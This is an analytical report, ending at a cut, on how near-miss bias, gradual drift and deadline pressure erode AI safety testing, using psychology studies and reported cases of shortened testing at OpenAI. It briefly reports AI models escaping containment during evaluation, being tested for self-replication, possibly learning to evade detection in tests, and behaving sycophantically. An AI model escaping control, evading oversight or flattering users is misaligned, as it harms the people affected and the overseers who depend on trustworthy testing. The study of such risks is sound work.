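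Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risks, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more inclined to protect themselves. On the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb, the researchers give the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happened to grow. The owner may decide that the house is well protected, which they call a "resilient" near miss, or that it was nearly destroyed, which they call a "vulnerable" one.

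People seem to worry more about a near miss when it did visible damage. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants who were told about an earlier, harmless near miss were less likely to prepare for a hurricane than those who were told nothing or who were told about a near miss with obvious bad effects. Participants' optimism varied with what they had been told, but their general appetite for risk did not.

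The wording of an AI company's incident log could influence whether its readers look into a failure. Suppose a model gives a user detailed instructions for making a toxin, and the user turns out to be a chemist checking the model's safeguards. The entry "no harm, user was a researcher" sounds reassuring, but if the same event were logged as "safeguards failed, and the next user may not be a researcher", a reader would probably want to know what went wrong.

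### How well the experiments hold up

Other researchers have confirmed part of this. Walmsley and Gilbey (2019), in *Understanding the past*, studied pilots flying by sight, for whom straying into cloud is often fatal. Dolan (2019) describes the experiment in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*. The 142 participating pilots read stories about a pilot who took off in doubtful weather. The stories began identically, but the pilot then either landed without incident, strayed into cloud and managed to turn back, or strayed into cloud and crashed. Participants judged pilots who had close calls much like those who had uneventful flights, even though surviving a close call took more luck.

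But the outcome the pilots read about did not appear to affect their later decisions, and Walmsley and Gilbey had enough participants for an adequate test. This matters because misjudging a past decision does harm mainly by changing the next one. The study was not an exact repeat of Dillon and Tinsley's, because it tested the effect of a vivid memory, and most of the pilots flew small aircraft and had limited experience. Still, there is better evidence that people judge lucky decisions too kindly than that they then take more risks.

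Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, reported four studies of whether people misread near misses more when they think concretely than when they think abstractly. In the first two, people who were thinking concretely judged a lucky project manager more favourably. The other two examined decisions after a near miss, including some about natural disasters, and also found that the style of thinking mattered. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) casts doubt on the theory behind this explanation. It describes an attempt to repeat 20 published studies of the theory with 6,513 participants, in which 19 of the studies failed to replicate. This weakens Kirshner's account of why people misread near misses, but the audit did not directly test whether they misread them.

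Some real-world evidence points the other way. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, included 106 who had had a close call in the past year. Most of them saw farm work as relatively dangerous; the share ranged from 78 per cent for livestock to 91 per cent for general risks to themselves. They may have worked on more dangerous farms to begin with, and this kind of survey cannot show whether they did. It may also be that nearly being crushed by an animal frightens people in a way that reading about a near miss does not, since most of the experiments used written scenarios.

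Organisations may learn from near misses better than individuals do. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports a study by Dillon, Tinsley and Peter Madsen that found airlines learn from near misses, though not as well as they could. International aviation rules define a near miss as an occurrence, other than an accident, that affected or could have affected the safety of a flight, so staff do not have to feel alarmed before they report one. AI companies have less practice at learning from near misses, so it would be unwise to assume that they do it as well as airlines.

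Safety staff might also be less prone to the error than other people. *Interpreting near misses*, a commentary from AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, argues that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings. The experiments give some reason to doubt that safety staff are less prone to the error, because NASA staff and risk experts made the same mistake as everyone else. But not all of those participants worked in safety, and none of the experiments included people who test AI models.

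### When every release is a different model

The shuttle calculation assumed that the risk was the same on every flight. That was roughly reasonable because the shuttle's design changed little, although the risk also depended heavily on the day's weather. The assumption is much less reasonable for AI models, since companies usually release a new model because it can do more than the last one.

If a company's first model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the risk doubles with every release, the second model carries a risk of 0.2 per cent, the third 0.4 per cent, and the eighth 12.8 per cent. The chance that all eight avoid a disaster is about 77 per cent, so the company will probably reach its ninth release with a perfect record, and that release carries a risk of 25.6 per cent.

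If the company used the shuttle formula, it would grow more confident as the danger increased. After four releases without a disaster, the formula puts the upper limit on the risk at 53 per cent, while the true risk of the fifth release is 1.6 per cent. After nine, the limit falls to 28 per cent, but the true risk of the tenth release is 51.2 per cent. The company has a 57 per cent chance of completing nine releases without a disaster.

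The company also could not tell from its record that the risk was doubling. If the risk had stayed at 0.1 per cent, the chance of eight clean releases would have been 99 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the example. Eight clean releases are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under constant risk, so they are weak evidence that the risk is not rising.

The doubling is hypothetical, and the real risk could fall over time. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, and Feynman noted that 13 of them came in the first half of that time, because engineers kept finding and fixing faults. AI companies fix faults too, and a newer model may have better safeguards than an older one. Whether the risk rises or falls depends on whether safeguards improve faster than dangerous abilities. A run of releases without incident is likely either way, so a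 company has to measure both the safeguards and the abilities.

Barkett and colleagues argue that the AI industry as a whole makes this mistake. In their view, each generation of models that companies deploy without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, even as the models become more capable. They also think companies treat a deployment without incident as confirmation that the tests were good. This is plausible, but they do not identify a release that safety staff or company leaders approved for this reason.

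A model that knows too little to help a novice produce a dangerous virus will cause no harm of that kind, whether or not its safeguards work. The safeguards start to matter only when a later model has that knowledge. The earlier deployment may have shown that they stop people who ask clumsily, but it could not show that they stop someone who would otherwise have obtained useful help.

Past releases are much more informative when the part that might fail has stayed the same. If a company offers an existing model to more customers of the same kind, the model's record is a good guide to what they will experience. The record is also a fairly good guide to a version with a little extra training, if tests show no new dangerous ability. A filter that has blocked a certain kind of request for a year will probably keep blocking it when used with a new model, as long as users do not find new ways to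 phrase the request. OpenAI's rule about when a release needs new work is sensible in this respect because it is based on the model's abilities and not on how few problems the last release had.

### What a safety team can conclude from a quiet deployment

The June reviewer in the fictional company was reassured because the March release had gone without incident. Treated as a single trial, that release puts an upper limit of 95 per cent on the risk.

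A safety team can do better by counting uses of a model instead of releases. If a model has had a million conversations without a certain kind of failure, the same formula puts the upper limit at about three failures per million. For common and visible problems, such as insulting customers, this is strong evidence, and a team can reasonably rely on it for the same model in the same setting. For a catastrophe it is weak evidence, because a billion conversations at that rate could still include 3,000 failures. The calculation also holds only if past conversations are a fair sample of future ones, so a million conversations with ordinary users don't show how the model would respond to a skilled attacker.

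A clean record is also evidence of safety only if the team could have noticed failures. If its monitoring catches only one harmful conversation in ten, the upper limit on the rate of harmful conversations rises from three per million to thirty. The team could measure its detection rate by planting test attacks in the live system and counting how many the monitors flag. Some harms would still stay hidden, because a user can take information from a conversation and act on it months later. A deployment record can therefore support at most a claim of "no known incidents", which means little unless the team also reports how hard it looked.

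A deployment record leaves out whatever happens before release, so it would not include an incident in July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was still evaluating escaped containment and compromised another organisation's live systems. Barkett and colleagues recount the incident from OpenAI's own report.

A team needs evidence about the more capable model itself. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating past deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring new evidence of safety for each generation. The team would have to ask skilled people to try to bring out the new model's dangerous abilities, and then have others attack the new model's safeguards. To reuse an older result, the team should write down which facts about the older model the result depended on and check that they hold for the new one. The March waiver in the fictional example would have passed this check, but the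 June one would not.

Barkett and colleagues also recommend a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine before a release that it has ended in disaster and work out which decisions led there. This challenges the assumption that the next release will go like the last, but it may not be enough. Walmsley's doctoral thesis, *Flights into deteriorating weather conditions* (2016), tested a related method on 101 pilots by encouraging them to consider alternatives before making a judgement. The method largely failed to reduce their biases, including the habit of judging decisions by their outcomes. A pre-mortem would probably work better if the team had to run a test for each route to disaster it identified, and could not dismiss one because the last release went well.

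## Why a series of small changes goes unnoticed

Suppose a company tests each new model for 24 weeks before release. To keep up with faster competitors, it cuts the test period by 20 per cent at each of its next ten releases. Each time, the head of testing can truthfully tell colleagues that testers still have four-fifths of the time they had for the previous release. By the tenth release, they have about 2.6 weeks.

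| Release | Test period | Time removed | Share of the original period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 24 weeks | none | 100% |
| 1 | 19.2 weeks | 4.8 weeks | 80% |
| 2 | 15.4 weeks | 3.8 weeks | 64% |
| 3 | 12.3 weeks | 3.1 weeks | 51% |
| 5 | 7.9 weeks | 2.0 weeks | 33% |
| 8 | 4.0 weeks | 1.0 week | 17% |
| 10 | 2.6 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 11% |

Each cut shortens the test period by 20 per cent, so after n cuts it lasts 24 × 0.8^n weeks. Whether anyone in this hypothetical company objects depends on what they compare each new period with. Some people use a moving baseline, the period for the previous release. If the only rule is that no single cut may exceed 25 per cent, the company never breaks it, even though ten cuts shorten the period by 89 per cent. Others use a fixed baseline, the original 24 weeks. If a rule requires at least 70 per cent of that, or 16.8 weeks, the company breaks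 it at the second cut.

The later cuts also look milder. The first removes nearly five weeks and the tenth removes four and a half days, so a manager who looks only at the calendar would find the tenth the easiest to approve, even though it leaves the testers with the least time.

A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. If new software lets testers do a month's work in a week, 24 weeks becomes arbitrary and the rule wastes time. When a cut breaks the rule, someone has to defend the total change since the start, though the cut may still be justified. If the defence is good, the company can openly adopt a new baseline and log the old figure beside the reason for replacing it. This works only if resets are rare. A company that reset the baseline to the current period at every breach would still reach 2.6 weeks by the tenth release, after five resets.

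For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI compares how much a model helps novices with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the best one already on the market, a long series of models could each add a little help without any of them crossing the threshold.

### The penny jar experiments

People use past actions as the benchmark for new ones, a habit psychologists call the "induction mechanism". If last month's conduct was acceptable, slightly different conduct seems acceptable too. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes a soldier who described this at the Abu Ghraib prison. She was shocked at first by how guards treated the inmates, but once she had seen something worse, "the day before was not so bad".

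In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested whether people are more accepting of a change when it happens gradually. They showed 76 people, mostly students, 16 pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. From then on both groups judged the same figures, and the gradual group approved 52 per cent of them, compared with 24 per cent in the abrupt group.

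Participants may have noticed the inflation and gone along with it for money. They earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved and nothing for rejecting one, but a computer checked one decision in ten and fined them $5 for approving a bad estimate. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents against an average fine of 50 cents, so they had little to gain. In a later experiment with 148 people, some participants received a flat fee whatever they decided, and the gradual group still approved more than the abrupt group (31 per cent against 16). In another, 65 people earned a dollar for each correct judgment, and approval fell to 19 per cent in the gradual group and 3 per cent in the abrupt group.

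Another 74 people went through the first 12 rounds and then made their own estimates, for which they were paid based on accuracy. On average, the gradual group estimated that the jar held $11.14, and the abrupt group estimated $10.23. The gradual group's view of the amount had shifted, but not nearly enough for most of them to believe the jar held $14.

The experiment's design allows a simpler explanation. The abrupt group saw ten accurate estimates, which taught them what $10 in pennies looks like, while the gradual group saw inflated estimates from the second round onwards. The abrupt group may have rejected more estimates because of this training, and the suddenness of the jump may have mattered less.

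These results no longer deserve much weight. According to Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Francesca Gino report who handled the data, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Max Bazerman did not have the raw data. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote there that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it had not confirmed the results, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims.

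Researchers have also questioned the data in other papers by Gino. In *A post mortem on the Gino case* (2025), Zoé Ziani reports that she could not reproduce a 2014 study that Gino co-wrote, and found "serious anomalies" when she compared its data with her own. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* describes another failed replication, of a study on how chance outcomes affect whether people judge a decision to be ethical. Neither shows a problem with the penny jar data, but the 2009 paper failed to replicate, which is reason enough not to rely on it.

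### Small steps and sudden leaps

*The Slippery Slope* (2015), by Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, not including Gino, examined people's own cheating. In one of its experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, 73 students solved problems for pay that stayed constant, jumped or rose gradually. *How unethical behavior becomes habit*, a later article by Welsh, Ordóñez and Gino, gives some figures. According to the passage quoted by Big Think, half the participants cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round, and 60 per cent cheated for $2.50 in the last. Among people who had no chance to cheat in the first two rounds, only about 30 per cent cheated for $2.50.

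Welsh and colleagues attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why a wrong act isn't really wrong. But the gradual group also had two earlier rounds in which to learn that nobody would catch them. Those uneventful rounds could have reassured them, as 24 safe flights reassured NASA's managers, and this could explain some of the difference. The groups were also small, and research on dishonesty has often failed to replicate. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) still cites the study as evidence that gradual change makes moral disengagement easier. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen* examines how satisfaction with pay affects whether the slippery slope disappears.

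The best contrary evidence comes from *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017). In its first experiment, 86 students each played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for public contracts, and could bribe the official in charge. One group could first invite the official to a banquet, which gave a limited advantage, and later add a private holiday, which guaranteed it. The other group could offer the holiday straight away. Both routes cost the same overall, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*.

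The slippery slope theory predicts that severe bribery will be more common in the gradual group, but Köbis and colleagues found that it was less common. Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when the chance came abruptly. For example, if 20 per cent of the gradual group had offered the holiday, about 55 per cent of the abrupt group would have done so. Three more experiments had similar results, including one in which people played for real money and one in which real people filled every role.

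Two of the researchers suggest a reason in Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*. People want to think of themselves as honest, and a single bribe is easier to explain away as a one-off than a series. The gradual route also required two corrupt decisions, which gave people an extra chance to stop.

Köbis and colleagues provide stronger evidence than either study supporting the slippery slope, because they found the same pattern four times, kept the payoffs constant and published their data. Their results count heavily against the idea that serious misconduct usually starts small. The results are less informative about normalization of deviance, because the participants knew that bribery was wrong and rated the severe kind as worse, whereas Vaughan's engineers thought their actions were acceptable. The experiment by Welsh and colleagues has the same limitation, since people who claim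 pay for problems they haven't solved presumably know they are cheating.

AI companies should still take the finding seriously, because a safety team could also make one large exception. The team's head, faced with an important launch, might cut testing from 24 weeks to three and call it a special case. People watching only for slow drift could miss this. The rule requiring 70 per cent of the original period would catch both the large cut and the ten small ones.

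Auditors are closer to safety testers than students are, since they check other people's work against written standards. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, auditors assessed the decisions of financial executives. They saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a bad tone, but a gradual build-up of misreporting did not affect their assessments. They were not more lenient, as we would expect if gradual change had lulled them. They also did not treat the build-up as a warning, which a good auditor might have done.

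### When the standard shifts with the cases

A reviewer's judgment can also shift because the mix of cases has changed. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 per cent. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call some shades blue that they had earlier called not blue.

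The same thing happened with ethical judgments. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 research proposals. Some were ambiguous, such as a proposal to give people a plant that would make them itch while telling them it relieves itching. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 per cent, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

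The students became stricter as violations became rarer, so writers who cite this research as evidence of slipping standards have the direction wrong. On this evidence, a safety team that saw fewer problems would start to object to smaller ones. Only one of the seven experiments tested the opposite change. Among its 22 students, those who saw blue dots become more common grew less willing to call a borderline dot blue. If the same applies to safety work, a team that sees troubling behaviour in more of its tests would start to treat borderline cases as normal. That would be a route to normalization of deviance, but the only direct evidence for it is this one small experiment.

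In an experiment with 37 students, Levari and colleagues also found that the shift in students' judgments was about as large when blue dots became rare suddenly as when they became rare gradually. The results support the idea that people judge a case by comparing it with recent ones, but not the idea that slow change is especially hard to notice.

The shift appeared even when students knew in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the researchers asked them to judge consistently and promised $10 to the five who did so best. So a manager may achieve little by just telling reviewers not to let their standards slip.

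Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin female bodies*, reports that another team found the same effect in judgments of women's weight. But Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the effect depends on whether people learn if their answers were right. They analyzed the answers of 51 people, for whom the share of blue dots fell from half to a tenth. Without feedback, people called more borderline dots blue, as in the original experiments. With feedback after each answer, they called fewer dots blue.

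Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are saying "no" more often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and so become more reluctant to raise an alarm. This fits earlier research on airport security, in which people searching simulated X-rays for guns and knives missed many more when the share of bags with weapons fell from 50 to 2 per cent.

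Safety testers probably get one-sided feedback. They soon hear about it when they flag an answer as dangerous and an expert finds it harmless, but nobody may ever discover a dangerous answer they missed. This would make testers more likely to miss rare dangers, although Lyu and colleagues gave feedback on every answer and did not test one-sided feedback. A company could correct the imbalance by mixing in cases that experts have already judged and telling testers which dangerous ones they missed.

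### From the laboratory to a safety team

Participants in these experiments made quick decisions alone, in a single sitting. Safety teams work together for months under written rules, so extending the results to these teams is mostly inference.

A written standard helps most when people can measure whether they have met it. Participants in the penny jar experiments signed for accuracy within 10 per cent, but they had to judge the jar by eye. Anyone can count weeks of testing. If a test period shrinks from 24 weeks to 2.6 and nobody objects, the reason is probably that nobody has the original figure available or is responsible for comparing the two, rather than a limit of human perception.

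Standards that rely on judgment are more exposed to gradual change. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and reviewers could apply those words more loosely each year without anyone editing the document. A team could check for this by keeping a few old cases with their original verdicts and having current reviewers judge the cases again without seeing those verdicts. If reviewers now passed cases that their predecessors had failed, the standard would have loosened.

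Working in a group could help maintain a standard or help erode it. Ethical Systems' *Cheating & Honesty* summarises research in which people inclined to cheat reinforced one another, while people who kept to the rules slowed the spread of cheating. One stubborn colleague may therefore do a lot to maintain a standard if managers act on that person's objections, but Thiokol's managers heard Boisjoly's and still recommended the launch.

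Staff turnover probably also makes the change harder to notice in some cases and easier in others. Someone who joins the hypothetical company after the sixth release finds a test period of 6.3 weeks. By the tenth release, this person has seen it fall by 59 per cent but has no memory of the 17.7 weeks cut earlier. If everyone from the early days has left, only written records preserve the fixed baseline. A newcomer who reads the original rule, however, sees the whole gap at once, without having approved any of the steps. New employees may be the people most likely to ask why a 24-week test takes less than three, provided that someone gives them the rule and they feel free to ask.

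Precedent makes each exception easier to repeat, as when the fictional head of testing wrote "same as March". But it can also protect a standard. If a team once delayed a launch to finish its tests, a tester can cite that decision the next time a manager wants to hurry.

Sunk effort gives people a reason to defend what they have already done. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw found that people put more money into a failing project if they had chosen it themselves. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for this. A manager who approved the first four cuts might be reluctant to reject the fifth, because rejecting it would cast doubt on the others. A successor would have less to defend, so turnover could weaken this pressure, though it also removes people who remember the original standard. Sunk effort could also protect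 the standard, since testers who have spent a year building an evaluation may fight to keep it.

A company could have each exception reviewed by someone who signed none of the earlier ones, and the form could show the original requirement beside the last approved figure. At the tenth release, the reviewer would then see that the proposal was for 2.6 weeks of testing and that the original rule required 24.

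## How deadlines shorten tests and delay safety reports

In the 24-week example, every change shortened the test period. The habit of comparing each decision with the last one can't explain this, because it would hide gradual increases just as well as gradual cuts. The cuts probably came from production pressure, the push from schedules, budgets and competitors to finish work sooner or more cheaply.

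### Why practice moves towards the edge

The best-known model of this pressure comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial accidents for decades. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as having three boundaries. Past the first, the work costs so much that the company fails; past the second, staff can't keep up with the workload; and past the third, the work is unsafe. Within these boundaries, people have a lot of freedom in how they do a job, and they keep trying small variations. Managers encourage the variations that save money, and staff prefer the ones that save effort. Both pressures push practice away from the first two boundaries and towards the third.

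Planned testing time can shrink even if nobody wants less safety. Suppose a company initially plans 40 days of testing per release, and the tests are equally likely to finish two days early or two days late. After an early finish, the planners adopt the shorter time for the next release, but they treat a late finish as a one-off and leave the plan alone. The plan then loses an average of one day per release, so after 20 releases it allows about 20 days.

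Rasmussen argues that people often can't see the safety boundary, so they can't stop at it. Hazardous industries use several layers of defence, and a breach in one has no visible effect while the others hold. How close one department is to danger also depends on what other departments have done. In one of his examples, the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, the people responsible for passenger numbers, cargo, schedules and docking had each tried to keep costs down, and none of them could see the combined effect. An AI company also has several layers of defence. If testers miss a dangerous ability, a filter may still block the requests that would use it, so a shortened test can look as good as a full one until the filter also fails.

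Scott Snook, a US Army officer, reached a related conclusion from a friendly-fire accident. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook attributes the accident to "practical drift", the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each unit adapts the rules to its own work but assumes that the others still follow the original ones. This does no harm while the units work apart, but it becomes dangerous when they suddenly depend on one another.

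Two teams at an AI company might each make a cut that looks reasonable to them. Testers might drop a check on the safeguards because they expect the monitoring team to catch any abuse. Meanwhile, the monitoring team might review fewer conversations because it assumes the testers would have found anything serious.

Rasmussen and Snook both worked backwards from accidents, so their evidence has the same selection problem as the research on Challenger. Rasmussen also gives no way to calculate how fast practice will move or where it will stop. Commercial pressure can also favour safety, such as when a company fears lawsuits or wants to attract cautious customers. Rasmussen accepts that safety campaigns can counter pressure to cut margins, but only while someone keeps them going. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible, and thought that working close to a known limit could be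 safer than demanding a wide margin that wears away under pressure. His model gives a reason to expect shorter tests, but it isn't evidence that a particular company has weakened its testing.

### How a release date shifts the burden of proof

Without a release date, testers finish their work before anyone decides whether the model is ready. Once leaders have set a date, the company will release the model unless somebody gives a good reason not to. The best reason would be a test result, but nobody has had time to run the necessary tests. Thiokol's engineers were in this position the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to show that the motor would fail in order to stop the launch.

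Unfinished tests are easy to mistake for good news. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious fault, and four weeks of testing would find such a fault 80 per cent of the time. If the chance of finding it is the same each week, one week of testing would find it only 33 per cent of the time. When testers find nothing, the chance that the model has the fault drops to about 2 per cent after four weeks, but only to about 7 per cent after one. In both cases, the testers would report that they had found no serious problems. A team with only one week to test would have more reason to ask for a delay, but no result to support the request.

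OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the best-documented case of this pressure in AI. Three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, told The Washington Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and testers completed the evaluations in a single week despite complaints from employees.

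A representative of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but thought a week was enough. The team had held dry runs beforehand and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. In April the representative and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but said it would allow more time in future.

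The fallback was a sensible precaution because it let the team object to the new version without cancelling the launch. But it depended on the testers finding something alarming. If they had run out of time to investigate, they would still have had to argue for a delay.

The company's leaders chose the date, and the safety team compressed its work to fit. The people involved recognised this as production pressure and, according to the team's representative, concluded afterwards, "Let's not do it again." This suggests they had not accepted the shortened schedule as normal. Normalization would have begun if later teams had treated one week as the usual allowance.

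Companies can still delay a release despite competition, and two did so in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it was delaying Astra while it strengthened its security (The Washington Post, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026).

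A legal minimum testing period would require anyone who wants to deploy a model sooner to justify it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting with 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The developer would give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact version of the model, and until the period ended, staff could use that version only for safety tests. The auditor could make an exception for a specific emergency. This would give companies the kind of visible boundary that Rasmussen wanted, but a company could wait ten days without testing much.

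### From six months to a few days

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the company spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launching the model in March 2023. Critics often contrast this with the few days OpenAI gave testers in 2025, but the six months also included building safeguards and retraining the model, and some of the testing began even earlier. OpenAI said it took six months partly because it was concerned that a race between developers would lower safety standards. Forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months would ease the race further.

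The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate OpenAI's models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. Some testers had less than a week, and one current tester called the cut in testing time "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. They were testing o3. Sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

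OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the publication Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework.

Eight sources, at least one of them a current tester, make it hard to doubt that testers had less time than they wanted. But the comparison is between one stage of the work on o3 and the whole safety programme for GPT-4. The one-week figure for GPT-4o has the same problem, because it covers only the tests for catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of that model from early March to late June 2024, although part of this testing took place after the launch.

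Former staff also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete. One called it "bad practice" to release a model that differs from the one tested, according to Outsource Accelerator. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The problem was not new in 2025. OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, but an important outside test did not cover the model it released. The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, but it never had the final version, which was better in some relevant ways. It also could not fine-tune the versions it did have.

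The most specific complaint is that OpenAI may have stopped doing some tests it had committed to. It had said it would fine-tune special versions of its models to find out how much they could help with serious misuse, such as making biological weapons. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o but gave no such results for newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

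This is closer to normalization of deviance than the shorter schedule is, because OpenAI had a stated commitment to depart from. It also resembles the fictional expert exercise that dropped off the checklist. But it isn't publicly known who decided against fine-tuning the newer models, or whether that person thought the commitment still applied. Staff may not have known either, which might be an example of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised or whether anyone had done it.

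The tester who called the cut reckless clearly had not accepted it. Managers may have, since OpenAI promised more time after GPT-4o, yet less than a year later testers were again complaining that they had only days. A planning document that cited GPT-4o to justify o3's schedule would be good evidence of normalization, but the reports from 2024 and 2025 contain nothing like that.

Most of the available figures for later models come from outside testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects them from system cards and the testers' own reports. The table also includes the earlier cases.

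| Model | Release | Who did the work | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI | 6 months | Safety research, risk assessment and changes to the model |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's Preparedness team | 1 week | Tests for catastrophic risks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of METR's work |
| o3 | April 2025 | Staff and outside groups | Days | Evaluations described to the Financial Times |
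| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | Access before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days | Access before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR's evaluation |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | Biology tests on two checkpoints |

The table shows no steady decline after GPT-4o. METR had more time with GPT-5 than it had needed for most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and SecureBio had eight days in 2026, close to the week OpenAI's own team had in 2024. Any sharp fall in testing time came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But the outside testers had different tasks, and their time with a model doesn't reliably indicate how long the company's staff spent testing it. There are also too few figures for 2026 to show a trend.

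### What would count as less testing

The number of hours spent testing each model is a poor measure of how well it was tested. A company that automates its tests and reuses old results could cut its test period by 90% and still test almost as thoroughly. But an unchanged test period could become too short, because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear. annawang gives examples of problems that arise in long tasks, in models with memory, and when many copies work together.

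In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had discussed this risk for some time but had no specific test for it before release, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Doubling the time spent on the existing tests might not have revealed the problem.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not verify that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked. OpenAI said that it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. That may be true, but the institute had no test of its own to support it, and a table of testing times would not show this gap.

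Some questions may need more access rather than more time. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that if future models misbehaved much less in tests, they might only have learned to avoid detection. Checking this would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release evaluations don't give testers. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that outside groups could assess its models during training, which would also leave less to do in the final weeks before release. But it named no partner and set no terms of access, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026).

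A blind re-test of old cases, like the one suggested for reviewers' judgments, would show whether faster tests miss more faults. The company would give its current testers older models in which slower tests had found serious faults, and count how many they caught. If the slow process had found 20 faults and the fast one found 19, the company could fairly claim to have become more efficient. If the fast one found only 12, the company would have lost a lot of coverage to save time. Newer faults may be harder to find than old ones, so the company should also plant some new ones in the test models.

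A detection rate covers only the risks that someone tested for. For each release, the company would also have to list the risks in its safety framework and record what testers did about each one. The record would show whether they tested the released version, whether they fine-tuned it and attacked its final safeguards, and whether the people deciding on release got the results in time. With both the detection rate and this record, a reader could tell whether a week of testing was efficient or incomplete.

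### Reports that come after the model

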